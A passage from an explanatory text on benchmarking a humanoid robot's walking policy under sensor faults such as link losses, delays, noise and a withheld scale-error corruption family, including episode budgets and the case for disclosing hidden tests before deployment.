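| Link loss at the worst moment of the stride | 2 steps (40 ms) | 10 steps (200 ms) | Random timing hides a vulnerable moment |
| One joint sensor reads zero | 50 steps (1 s) | Whole episode | It does not use the other sensors to compensate |
| Delay, noise and random link losses together | Normal level of each | Severe level of each | It has too little margin to handle several faults |
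| One leg's joint readings too large (withheld) | 5% | 15% | It is prepared only for the faults its developers expected |

A rough calculation shows whether the link losses are reasonable. If the robot's body is half a metre above the ground and, without correction, tips like an upright pole, an error in its estimated tilt grows by up to 9% per step. At that rate, the error would grow by a factor of 1.2 in two steps, 2.4 in ten and 84 in a full second, turning 0.5° into 42°. A ten-step loss is therefore hard but possible to survive, while a one-second loss of all readings mainly tests whether the robot can lie down safely.

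An evaluator can easily find the worst moment in the stride for a link loss by trial. If one stride takes half a second, the loss can start at any of 25 timesteps, so testing each starting point with 20 episodes takes 500 episodes. The evaluator then tests the most harmful starting point again with new episodes. This is an adversarial test, but the adversary controls only the timing of a fault that the robot is known to have.

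The plan has 16 corrupted settings and one without corruption. At 200 episodes each, it takes 3,400 simulated episodes, plus the search for the worst moment. The evaluator should record falls as well as the return. In Chen and colleagues' test of a Unitree G1 humanoid with delayed actions, the two highest-scoring policies stayed upright in only about a quarter of the episodes.

A few settings are worth repeating on the physical robot to check the simulator. The robot already has a delay of 40 milliseconds, or two steps, so adding two more on the hardware gives a total of four, which is the severe level in the table rather than the normal one.

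### Keeping one family from the developers

Developers who know every test can train their policy on all of them. This is useful when the tests match the robot's faults, but the scores are then weak evidence of how the policy would handle an unexpected fault. Yang and colleagues' cart-pole policies did clearly worse on unfamiliar corruptions than on familiar ones, and a test that included only familiar corruptions would have missed this.

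The withheld family should differ in kind from the disclosed ones. Uniform noise would be a poor choice here because training with Gaussian noise already exposes a policy to something very similar. The plan withholds a scale error, which a badly calibrated sensor could plausibly cause. Unlike noise, this error doesn't average out, and unlike a constant offset, it changes as the leg moves. It also doesn't delay or remove any information. In a real evaluation, the developers would receive the table without its last row.

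One withheld family is only one example of an unexpected fault. A policy that copes with the scale error may fail when the cables of two sensors are swapped. Developers can also train on the withheld family as soon as they learn the result, so an annual benchmark needs a new one each year and can move the old one to the public set.

Withholding a known hazard also has a drawback, because developers cannot fix a weakness they don't know about. The evaluator should therefore reveal the corruption family after scoring the policy and before anyone deploys the robot. If the developers then retrain the policy, its new score on that family measures how well they fixed the problem. Testing how the policy handles unexpected corruptions then requires another withheld family.
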